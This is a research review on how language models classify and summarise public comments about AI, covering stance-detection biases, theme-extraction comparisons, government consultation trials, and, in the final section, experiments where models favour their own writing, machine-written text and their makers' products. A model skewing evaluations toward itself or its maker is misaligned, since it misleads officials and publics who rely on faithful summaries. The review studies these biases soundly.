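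Another inference is that, on the topic of AI, models will probably misclassify people whose views don't fit their party. For example, a model that links conservative language with dislike of regulation could miss conservatives who want strict AI laws, and so understate concern about AI on the right.

### The Zurich experiment on named sources

Comments to a public consultation often begin with the name of the person or organisation that sent them. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether information about a text's source changes a model's verdict on it.

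One study used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, social media regulation and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. Every model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions. In one, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. Most of these attributions were false. With these 192,000 ratings, the researchers could compare responses to identical text.

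When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of model and writer. When the author was given as "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 percentage points across all topics. On Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza combined, its agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2. The drop for o3-mini was 2.6 points, and Mistral's 4.5-point drop was not statistically significant.

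Individual verdicts changed far more than these averages. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to follow the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting publicly funded universal healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the idea didn't match the American system.

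Germani and Spitale argue that this happens because the models infer what someone from the stated country would normally believe and mark the statement down if it differs, not because of simple hostility to a nationality. Some results fit this explanation well. On Gaza, for instance, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person. The researchers could not establish whether the behavior comes from the training text or from later tuning.

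The University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, gives a drop of "up to 75 percent" for DeepSeek on topics such as Taiwan, much larger than the paper's 24-point average for international topics. As a simple check, the press release suggests running the same texts with and without the source.

The ratings measured agreement with a text, and a model can disagree with a text and still label its stance correctly. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) studied a task closer to stance labelling, classifying the political ideology of news articles and YouTube videos. They found that telling the model the source influenced its classification.

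If the same thing happens with comments on AI, a model might misread a trade union's comment welcoming AI as opposition, or miss a software company's call for strict regulation. Each group would then seem to hold the view outsiders expect of it. The overall estimate of concern could be too high or too low, depending on who had commented.

### Dialect and indirect language

*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) grouped posts from existing benchmarks by dialect and complexity to test whether these traits affect the stance that models assign. Models wrongly associated African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, and simple writing with support for legalising marijuana. The study did not cover AI. If models also associate simple writing with fear of technology, they would overstate concern among people who write plainly, while the opposite association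 would lead them to understate it.

Accuracy also depends on how directly people express their stance. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, scored texts on seven features that affect how hard stance is to infer, such as whether the text names the target, whether it relies on sarcasm or background knowledge, and whether its tone matches its stance. They combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini correctly labeled 86% of SemEval-2016 tweets with an index between 0.1 and 0.2, but 38% of those with an index above 0.8.

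The type of mistake also depended on how direct the tweet was. Models chose "against" too often on direct tweets and "none" too often on very indirect ones. GPT-4o-mini chose "none" for 75% of tweets above 0.8. GPT-4o made the first mistake less often but the second more often. Niu and Zhang then tried 15 remedies on the 187 hardest tweets, including worked examples, Wikipedia searches and debates between models. Most of these reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. A prompt that encouraged the model to look for implied meaning produced more false stances, and one that urged caution produced more false "none" labels.

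The models in this study are now old. A language model also scored the difficulty of the texts, although two other models gave similar scores. If newer models still behave this way, the effect on measured concern would again depend on the target. Too many "against" labels would overstate opposition to AI, but they would also overstate opposition to AI regulation, which would make the public look less worried. With either target, the models would tend to label indirect expressions of worry ("my daughter was going to be an illustrator") as "none".

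### Neutral, mixed and sarcastic texts

In the Arabic competition, the winning system on women driving had an average F1 of 0.90 for "for" and "against", but only 0.66 when the average included "none". Its F1 for "none" alone must therefore have been about 0.20, though this figure is imprecise because only about 34 of the 352 tweets had that label. A team that looked only at the first average would have missed how poorly the system detected "none". Li and colleagues found a smaller gap in the Chinese conversations, where GPT-5.6 scored 0.59 for neutral messages and about 0.80 for the other two labels. On the English texts, neutral was its best label.

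Mild opinions are also harder to classify. *USDC* (2024), a dataset of long conversations, used a scale of stances instead of three labels. People and models largely agreed on who was "strongly against" something, but often disagreed about who was "somewhat against" it. Someone who uses AI at work and worries about it a little would probably fall into this harder category.

It is harder to assess how well models detect sarcasm, because the scores above combine it with other difficulties. *PolitiSky24* notes that models also miss signals that only make sense to someone who knows the community, such as a blue heart next to a wave emoji to show support for the Democratic Party. A model that takes sarcastic praise of chatbots literally would understate concern about AI, and one that misses a community's symbols could overstate or understate it.

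### Tests on texts about AI

Few tests of stance detection have a target connected with AI, and those that do are small. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, come closest to a direct test. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to label Reddit posts as positive, negative or neutral towards the chatbot mentioned, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Although they call this sentiment, they define it as the author's stance towards the system. To check the model, three people labelled 150 posts. The model's F1, averaged with more weight for the commoner labels, was 0.82 against the majority's choice. Its published error rates imply these totals:

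| Label | Posts, according to people | Posts, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 42 | 51 |
| Neutral | 82 | 65 |
| Positive | 26 | 34 |

The model labeled some posts as positive or negative where people saw no opinion, despite instructions to choose "neutral" unless the author stated a view. It added about as many positive labels as negative ones, so the balance between them hardly changed. But a headline about "growing anger at chatbots" would use the share of negative posts, which was 28% by people's labels and 34% by the model's.

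In the full collection, the model labelled 38% of posts negative and 20% positive. If it made similar mistakes there, both figures are too high. The 150 posts can't be used to correct these figures, because the researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each label an earlier classifier had assigned instead of sampling at random. They also don't report whether the model made different mistakes about OpenAI's products than about its rivals'.

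Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied attitudes to the data centres that AI companies need. DeepSeek v3.1 labelled about 800 Reddit posts, classing 31% as opposed to data centres and 12% as supportive. To check its labels, two engineers labelled 300 of the same posts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.79 between the engineers and averaged 0.66 between the model and each engineer.

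The labelling rules may have mattered more than this difference. One rule counted posts that report the rejection of a data centre as "against", whether or not the person posting gave an opinion, which would tend to overstate opposition. The engineers and the model all followed this rule, so we can't tell from their agreement whether it mislabelled neutral news reports. The "for" label was the least precise. When the researchers looked for themes in the 96 posts that had it, they kept only 12 and discarded the rest because they fitted no theme or did not seem favourable after all. This unreliable label would tend to overstate support for data centres.

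Several other studies compare models with people on narrower questions about AI. *Are you an AI?* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify how clients of a crisis counselling service felt about its possible use of AI. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort written answers about AI agents by theme, after a check on just 30 answers. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) used DeepSeek to judge how strongly Chinese social media users believed in fortune-telling by chatbot. The table gives their results as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

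| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Are you an AI?* | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Koyama and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| *Divination by Prompt* | above 0.90 | above 0.60 |

The largest gap is in the study of fortune-telling, where the model had to infer the strength of a belief on a five-point scale. The figures are only roughly comparable, because some compare the model directly with people and others measure agreement among the whole group, including the model.

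Models have also labelled texts about the risks of AI. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorted the risks that Reddit users reported into seven categories and matched 87% of 200 human labels. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) checked whether articles about language models in healthcare disclosed risks, and had a macro-F1 of 0.74 on 100 articles. *Unmitigated?* (2026) looked for 24 kinds of AI risk in company documents, where agreement between human coders was only 0.43 to 0.72. Finding a mention of risk is a different task from finding worry, since a company can list a risk because its lawyers require it.

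The choice of tool can greatly affect the results. In *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (2025), human reviewers agreed with Meta's Llama 3 on 60% of a sample of posts on X and with a commercial sentiment tool on 27%. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) classified Reddit users' reactions to legal advice from AI. Replacing a keyword search with a language model raised the number of reactions classified as supportive from 202 to 584. The two counts give very different impressions of how people feel about AI advice, but the increase doesn't show which is more accurate.

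None of these studies tests how well models detect stance towards AI regulation, and none replaces "AI" with another technology while keeping the rest of the text the same. They therefore can't show whether models misread opinions about AI more often than opinions about other topics, or whether the models' errors favour AI.

### How much human disagreement excuses

Defenders of these tools can point out that the best models rarely mistake support for opposition. In the Chinese conversations that Li and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 confused the two in only 35 of 2,584 cases. Defenders can also point out that people often disagree about how to label stance. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supportive, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. The researchers then compared each student, and the model, with the consensus of the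 other three students. The model was at least as close to the consensus as the student was in 94% of comparisons.

Language models can't be expected to detect stance perfectly, but their errors can still distort a percentage based on thousands of labels, because one model's mistakes may not cancel out. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three models rated the stance of 200 texts, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for three people. Models trained on similar text could agree this closely and still make the same mistakes.

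## Comparisons of models sorting and summarising the same comments

People usually agree on whether a comment is for or against a rule, so researchers can score a model's stance labels as right or wrong. Themes are harder to score because two analysts who read the same 1,000 comments about AI might agree on who wants regulation but list different reasons, and both lists could be reasonable. A high score for stance is therefore weak evidence that a model's themes, or a summary based on them, preserve the range of arguments people made.

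### Four models and a rule about food shops

In May 2026, Najera and colleagues compared four models on 1,260 public comments about a US Department of Agriculture rule. The rule concerned what shops must stock if they accept SNAP benefits, which help people on low incomes buy food. Each model marked every writer as supporting or opposing the rule and named their main argument in one or two words.

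The researchers wrote five versions of the prompt. One was as short as possible, one used headings and bullet points, and one replaced words with near-synonyms. In another, they told the model it was a senior policy analyst, and in the last they added explanations and examples. To score stance, they labelled 150 comments themselves. The first two columns of figures in the table are averages over the five prompts, and the last column comes from a later test in which the models chose from a fixed list of themes.

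| Model | Stance correct | Number of themes | Theme correct, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 232 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 237 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 162 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 96% | 137 | 41% |

An agency that chose its model by stance accuracy would have picked Mistral Medium, which had the worst theme accuracy. Mistral's lead on stance over the lowest-scoring model was only about four comments in 150, so it may be due to chance. But the 29-point range in theme accuracy is too large to ignore, and the stance scores did not reflect it.

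GPT-5.4 produced about one theme for every five comments, which is too many for an official to use without grouping them further. Mistral's shorter list is easier to read but may combine arguments that the commenters would have kept separate.

To measure how far the lists overlapped, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels that two lists share divided by the number of different labels in the two lists combined:

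J = shared labels / all different labels

Suppose one model finds "job loss", "privacy" and "copyright" in some comments about AI, and another finds "job loss", "privacy", "deepfakes" and "regulation". They share two of the five distinct labels, so their Jaccard index (J) is 0.4. If the second model had written "unemployment" instead of "job loss", they would share only one of six and J would fall to 0.17, although the meaning is the same.

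The average similarity between lists of themes was 0.13 when the same model used different prompts and 0.03 when the models differed. For lists of 237 and 137 themes, 0.03 means that about 11 labels are identical. Najera and colleagues acknowledge that different vocabulary may explain part of the gap. In a smaller test, they used software to group labels with similar meanings, and the models' labels still often fell into different groups. Vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the result depends on how similar two labels must be to count as the same, and the researchers had no firm rule for setting that threshold.

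The study also compared the models comment by comment, using the theme each model chose most often. All four models agreed on only 1.4% of comments. For 78.3%, they gave three or four different themes, which the study calls deep disagreement. This figure probably includes many differences in wording. In the study's own example, the models' labels for a comment opposing the rule include "Reduced Access", "Access Exception" and "Food Access". An official would get much the same idea of the comment from any of these labels.

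### The effect of an expert list

The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories that experts had developed for an earlier study of the same comments. Each model used the list ten times.

| Result for each comment | Models' own themes | Expert list |
|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
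| Models disagree on stance | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, which seems partly right. When a comment makes three arguments and the model may choose only one category, the other two go uncounted even when the models agree. But a shared list also merges synonyms, and nothing is lost when four labels for food access become one. The study doesn't separate these two effects, so the fall from 78.3% to 12.4% doesn't show how many distinct arguments the list hid.

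The list may also have distorted how the models recorded stance. Each category was an argument either for the rule (seven) or against it (ten), and the prompt told the models to copy the stance from the category they chose. They could therefore label a supporter of the rule who wrote mainly about the cost of fridges as an opponent. This may be why the models disagreed on stance more often with the list and why their accuracy fell to between 91% and 93%. In a consultation on AI, the same design could label someone who favours licensing but complains about the paperwork as an opponent of licensing.

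The low scores for theme accuracy need similar caution. Some categories, such as "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food", are close in meaning, and a model scored nothing for a near match. The 150 human labels also represent one reading of the comments.

### One annotator and four models

In the last part of the study, a human annotator and the four models each labelled the same 40 comments independently. The sample had ten comments from each of the four rows of the table above, so it contained a much larger share of difficult comments than usual. The researchers then showed each model the other models' labels and let it revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds.

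GPT-5.4 and Gemini each revised nine labels, Llama and Mistral each revised 17, and the annotator revised 21. Twelve of the annotator's revisions matched an idea from the models' first labels, and the other nine introduced an idea that neither the models nor the annotator had used in the first round.

In one comment, a convenience store worker warned that a requirement to keep a set number of items on display would make fresh food spoil. GPT-5.4, Llama and Mistral labelled this as a burden on small businesses, and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". The annotator first wrote that the rules would restrict convenience stores' ability to operate, then changed this to "Unworkable requirements for convenience stores" after seeing a model's label. All of these are fair descriptions of the comment. A majority vote would choose the small-business label, but we can't tell from the vote whether the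 worker cared more about the business or the wasted food.

The nine new ideas are not necessarily things that only a person could see. No second person judged whether they were better than the models' labels, and the researchers say that their counts don't measure quality. A single annotator also can't show how much people would differ from each other, and four people might also have agreed on very few of the 1,260 comments. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reviewed earlier research on this kind of analysis and found no study in which human teams had independently drawn up themes from the same texts and compared them.

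Disagreement between models can show that a comment has several plausible readings, but not which one is correct. Najera and colleagues suggest using such disagreement to decide which comments people should read. Models that agree can still be wrong, since they could all have overlooked the same argument.

### Themes in what people write and say about AI

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues studied views on the economic impact of AI, a subject closer to this report's than food benefits. They compared the themes a model found with those in authoritative policy reports. To find the themes, they searched 25,691 Reddit communities, extracted 122,191 quotations from about 5.5 million posts, and had the model group the quotations. They also used this method on their 1,058 chatbot-led interviews with US adults.

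The method recovered many of the themes in the reports. It also found emerging concerns and concerns specific to particular communities. Eleven policy researchers who tried an early version on other topics thought it useful as a quick, rough input to their work, though some were sceptical about using social media because its users don't represent the population.

Published reports are useful for checking whether the model's themes are plausible, but they are a poor way to check whether it missed any. If a theme from the reports is missing from the model's list, the model may have dropped it, or the people on Reddit may never have raised it. Similarly, a theme that appears only in the model's list could be a concern that experts have overlooked or one that the model put together from unrelated remarks. Someone has to read a sample of the original posts to find out which explanation is right.

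Imbue, an AI company, used GPT-4 to study 1,198 individual submissions to a US government request for comment on AI accountability. Its *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA's AI RFC* reports that staff first asked models to summarise the submissions, but found that the summaries "often hid important content" and didn't accurately reflect the writers' concerns. It gives no figure for how often this happened. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the finding is better treated as an early warning than as a measure of how well current models summarise.

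The company switched to 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the author expressed concern about privacy or called for regulation. It compared GPT-4's answers with its own for 18 submissions and recruited 406 people to answer the same questions. GPT-4's answers were slightly closer to the company's than these people's were. Both made more false alarms than misses, reporting concerns about AI that the company's staff did not find in the text. Asking GPT-4 to reason before answering often led to more false alarms, because it produced evidence that wasn't in the submission.

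These results probably overstate how well the method works. Imbue rewrote or removed questions on which people disagreed, and adjusted its prompt using the same 18 submissions on which it reported the results. Even after the questions were revised, people agreed least on whether a writer feared that AI would behave uncontrollably or lack human values. These are among the most important concerns to detect when monitoring opinion about AI.

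The questions also limited what the analysis could find. None of the 15 asked whether the writer expected benefits from AI or opposed regulation. Someone who argued against new rules would get the same "no" for "calls for regulation" as someone who never mentioned them. Imbue asked its human participants how optimistic each writer was, but it had found the model's answers on a five-point scale unreliable. The tool therefore counted worries about AI in detail but had no category for enthusiasm, the opposite of the bias that readers might suspect from an AI company.

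### The UK government's trials

The largest published trials of these tools on real consultations come from the UK. In 2025 the Incubator for AI tested Consult on responses to the Scottish Government about regulating cosmetic procedures. Six officials reviewed each response with Consult's themes already ticked, and changed any they disagreed with. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult's F1 score, calculated for each response and then averaged, was 0.76. If a reviewer chose two themes and Consult found only one of them, for example, that response scored 0.67.

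A larger trial later that year used 125 reviewers and responses on reforming disability benefits. Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.82, while two reviewers scored 0.71 against each other. The Incubator for AI concluded that the tool's sorting was at least as good as a human process.

That conclusion is less certain than it seems because the reviewers were editing Consult's labels. If two people change different parts of the same draft, each version will be closer to the draft than to the other version. The two scores also come from different stages of the trial, and experts commented on the themes between those stages.

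The Department for Transport tested its own tool both with and without this problem. People sorted the responses without seeing the tool's output in the blind tests, but corrected the tool's labels in the live trials.

| Trial | Did reviewers see the tool's labels first? | Tool's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, blind | No | 0.75 |
| Transport, live | Yes | 0.93 |
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
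| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |

The transport trials used different consultations, so the texts may explain some of the difference between 0.75 and 0.93. But the difference is in the direction we would expect if reviewers tend to accept what they are shown, so Consult's scores might well be lower in a blind test.

The scores for responses organised by a campaign are another reason for caution. In the benefits trial, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers on these responses, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the next stage, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI considers this encouraging but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled. Clearer themes or fewer corrections by reviewers could account for the increase.

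The Incubator argues that policy teams care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts. The UK government announced that Consult had produced "nearly identical results" to those of the expert reviewers in the Scottish trial. Consult's ranking of a theme differed from the reviewers' by about one place on average, but on four of the six questions, one theme differed by four or five places. On one of the six questions, Consult counted 318 responses for the first theme and 277 for the second, whereas the reviewers counted 250 and 329. The three most common themes were the same, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer.

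### Trials of written summaries

The UK trials tested how well a tool sorts responses, not whether a written summary of them is faithful. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, tested summaries in 2024. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, Amazon ran the trial for ASIC using five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. After comparing several models, it chose Meta's Llama 2. The model was prompted for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context.

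Assessors scored summaries by the model and by people without knowing which was which. Futurism reported that the model's summaries scored 47% and the human ones 81%. According to passages of ASIC's report quoted by Riotact (2024), the assessors thought the model was poor at picking up nuance and context, and that its summaries could create more work because someone would have to check the facts.

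These scores are out of date because Llama 2 is several generations old. Five submissions would also be a small test for any model, and the report stressed that its results came from one model at one point in time. The blind scoring is still worth copying, because assessors may judge a summary more harshly or more generously if they know a machine wrote it.

In New Zealand, researchers at Victoria University of Wellington worked with three ministries (business, education and primary industries) to trial three language models for summarising and analysing consultation responses. RNZ's *Government using artificial intelligence to analyse public submissions* (2024) reported that the Transport Ministry had separately used AI to analyse submissions on changes to speed limits.

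### Omitted, softened and overgeneralised views

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. It might leave out an argument that few people made, make an angry objection sound mild, or attribute a view to "respondents" when only some of them hold it. Of these problems, the trials provide the most evidence about omission.

In the Department for Transport's blind tests, its tool found about 75% of the themes that people had found. That figure is somewhat uncertain because a language model decided whether two themes matched. In an earlier test by Francis and colleagues, which the department cites, 20 models found between 46% and 80% of human themes. When a model then sorted responses using its own themes, the best F1 score was only 0.45, because it couldn't assign a response to a theme it had missed. The department's tool looks separately for rare themes, and officials read a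 random sample of responses to check the list of themes before the tool sorts the rest.

In the Scottish trial, Consult often missed arguments that weren't on the list. Both Consult and the reviewers could mark a response as "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered. The reviewers did this 793 times and Consult did it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so anyone reading only Consult's results would have thought that those writers had offered no argument.

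Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" because they had forgotten that a suitable theme existed, so not every "Other" was a lost argument. The Incubator for AI reports that reviewers later realised Consult's original, longer list had covered most of the missing themes. The model had therefore identified many of the arguments before the tool and the officials shortened the list and lost them, which a better model would not necessarily prevent.

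In the benefits trial, reviewers found no suitable theme for 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 they checked. The Incubator for AI takes this as evidence that the list covered all the common themes, which seems fair. The rate was almost the same for people with and without a disability, so the list did not seem to leave out one group's arguments more than the other's. But the comparison of rankings excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. This is statistically reasonable, because a few responses can move a rare theme many places, but it also means that a tool could miss most of the people making an unusual argument without affecting its ranking score.

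The evidence on softening is less direct. An F1 score measures whether the tool chose the right theme, but not how strongly the writer felt. If someone writes that AI companies "stole my life's work" and a model files this under "copyright", the label counts as correct even though it leaves out the anger. In the Scottish trial, engineers used Consult to keep the themes neutrally worded when officials edited them. Neutral wording prevents a theme from favouring one side, but some reviewers chose "Other" because they needed somewhere to put negative responses. This suggests the themes left out some of the opposition in the comments, although nobody measured how much. Critics of Canada's AI consultation have similarly claimed that its summary played down conflict.

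Some examples also show overgeneralisation, though they don't show how common it is. Consult grouped remarks about different kinds of people under "all protected characteristics", a legal term for traits such as age, race and disability. The Scottish officials split this into a theme for each characteristic because they needed to know which group a concern was about.

People can overgeneralise too, sometimes after seeing a model's output. In the study by Najera and colleagues, a trainee dietitian supported the food rule because many families could not improve their health "due to financial limitations and lack of access to healthy foods". The annotator first wrote that the proposal "improves health of less-affluent people". After seeing a quotation that one of the models had selected, the annotator decided this was too narrow and changed it to "Proposal improves population health outcomes",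 which leaves out the poorer families the trainee was worried about.

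## Experiments on whether models favour themselves, their makers and AI

The errors in the trials of Consult and similar tools made some totals wrong, but they didn't obviously benefit anyone. Errors would matter more if they tended to benefit the companies that build language models. Researchers have looked for four tendencies that could have this effect. A model may rate its own output above equally good alternatives (self-preference), or rate machine-written text above human text, whichever model wrote it. It may also favour its maker's products, or favour AI itself as a subject or solution (pro-AI bias). Here, "favour" describes a pattern in a model's answers and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

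These tendencies would help different groups. Suppose a ministry asks Google's Gemini to pick the 50 strongest comments on an AI bill and summarise the rest. Self-preference would help people who drafted their comments with Gemini, and a preference for machine-written text would help anyone who used a chatbot. In the summary, Gemini might play down complaints about Google if it were biased towards its maker, or complaints about every AI company if it had a pro-AI bias.

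### A model's own writing

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had three language models compare summaries of news articles, and found that the models tended to favour their own. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But a model that chooses its own summary isn't biased if that summary is the best one, and researchers didn't check whether it was in early experiments of this kind.

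*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures a model's self-preference by comparing its scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgements of the same answers. If a model gives its answers 8 out of 10 on average and the independent judges give them 7.5, its self-preference is 0.5.

Even this comparison can mislead, because a model that gets a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to it and may choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) therefore replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a model chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, at most 4 percentage points can be self-preference.

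They applied this check to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in total, and only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. When they repeated the test with news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own weaker summaries about half the time, but chose other models' weaker summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. But on a test of general knowledge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points. These models are now old, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were weaker.

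Two experiments with newer models reached different results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by giving ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same 200 one-sentence ideas for a story and asking each to choose the 20 that would work best together. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

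GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. Most judges gave high scores to the same few models, so much of the difference reflected quality. After the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. Leaving out judges can distort a result, but an analysis that kept all ten and let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

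In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had models score texts that kept the models' own writing styles. In October 2026, three models each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, on subjects such as Brexit and sleep deprivation, and then scored all 90 texts from 0 to 10. Popov calculated how far each model's scores for its own family's texts differed from the scores expected from its general strictness and the texts' general quality.

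| Judge | Extra points for its own family's texts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 |

These differences are larger than they look, because in a related experiment the same models used less than half the scale. Gemini favoured its family's texts on all 30 briefs, while Claude marked its family's texts down on 25. However, with only three judges, the other two companies' models determine the measure of each text's quality, and they may have their own biases.

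Style could explain why Popov found self-preference and Chae and colleagues didn't. A model may give higher scores to text that it can predict easily, and it can usually predict text by related models more easily. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four older families of open models. No model judged its own answers, but some judged answers by another model in the same family.

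Their results also show how easily quality can pass for bias. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers in 62% of comparisons and the other families' answers in an average of 46%, which looks like a bias of 16 points. But Qwen's answers were good, and the other three judges favoured them 54.4% of the time. The better measure of bias keeps the answers the same and compares the judges:

family bias = own family's judge − average of the other judges

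For Qwen this is 62.0 − 54.4, or 7.6 points. The Yi judge's bias was also 7.6 points. It looked unbiased because it favoured Yi's answers only 49.7% of the time, but the other judges favoured them just 42.1% of the time. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it.

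Some models do seem to favour their own answers, but the effect is often smaller than early studies suggested, and models can also favour answers that aren't their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026), a review of this research, cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the alternative.

### Machine-written and human-written text

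The evidence that models prefer machine writing in general is stronger, but it comes from older models. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) used 109 product descriptions and 100 abstracts of scientific papers, all written by people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new versions from a list of each product's features or the text of each paper. These two models and others then chose between the human and machine versions, as if recommending a product to a client or picking a paper for a literature review. The models saw each pair in both orders, because some models tend to choose whatever comes first.

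GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over human-written ones 87% to 88% of the time. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B chose GPT-4's descriptions 95% to 96% of the time. Human research assistants, who didn't know who or what had written each description, chose GPT-4's only 28% of the time. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4's descriptions were simply better, although the researchers call their human comparison preliminary.

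The results for paper abstracts are less convincing evidence of bias. GPT-4 chose its own abstracts 77% of the time, but the assistants also chose them 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may just have been good at writing abstracts.

A larger version of the experiment, published in 2025, added film summaries and had the same five models both write and choose. This let Žatuchin test whether the models favoured their own text or machine text in general. The analysis controlled for how popular each writer was with all the models and how often each model chose machine text from any writer. In 21,828 choices, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than these two factors would predict (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The preference for machine text was far larger, with the five models choosing GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

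The experiment would very probably have detected a five-point preference for a model's own text, but it could easily have missed a three-point preference. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on the company's business. The counts behind the analysis are public, so others can check it.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, reports similar results for job applications. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common and had models rewrite them. After adjusting for quality, they found that the major models they tested had a bias of between 67% and 82% against the human versions. Preferences between machine versions were much less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over those of other models, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. Telling a model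 to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human résumés by 17% to 63%.

These comparisons all used models from 2024 or earlier and need repeating with current ones. Popov's newer experiments don't do this, because they never compare a human text with a machine text on the same subject. They did test author labels, by changing only the filename attached to a text. In the experiment with 90 machine-written texts, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points out of 10 lower when the filename contained a chatbot's name instead of a person's. A model could therefore favour the style of machine writing and still mark a text down when it carries a chatbot's name.

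In a public consultation, a preference for machine-written text would matter most when a model picks quotations or ranks arguments by strength. Comments polished with a chatbot would have an advantage, and the people who submit them are perhaps more comfortable with AI than other commenters. But campaigners against AI can use chatbots too, so the effect on the balance of opinion is hard to predict. The preference would matter less when a model only labels each comment as for or against a rule, because that task doesn't depend on how well the comment is written.

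### The maker's products and name

Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. They compared the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. The tendency was strongest in OpenAI's models.

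That is equivalent to moving a product up one place in one of every five rankings. Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard, since a model might recommend a product for its price or ease of use. But such reasons would explain why all three showed the same tendency only if they favoured each company in its own model's rankings.

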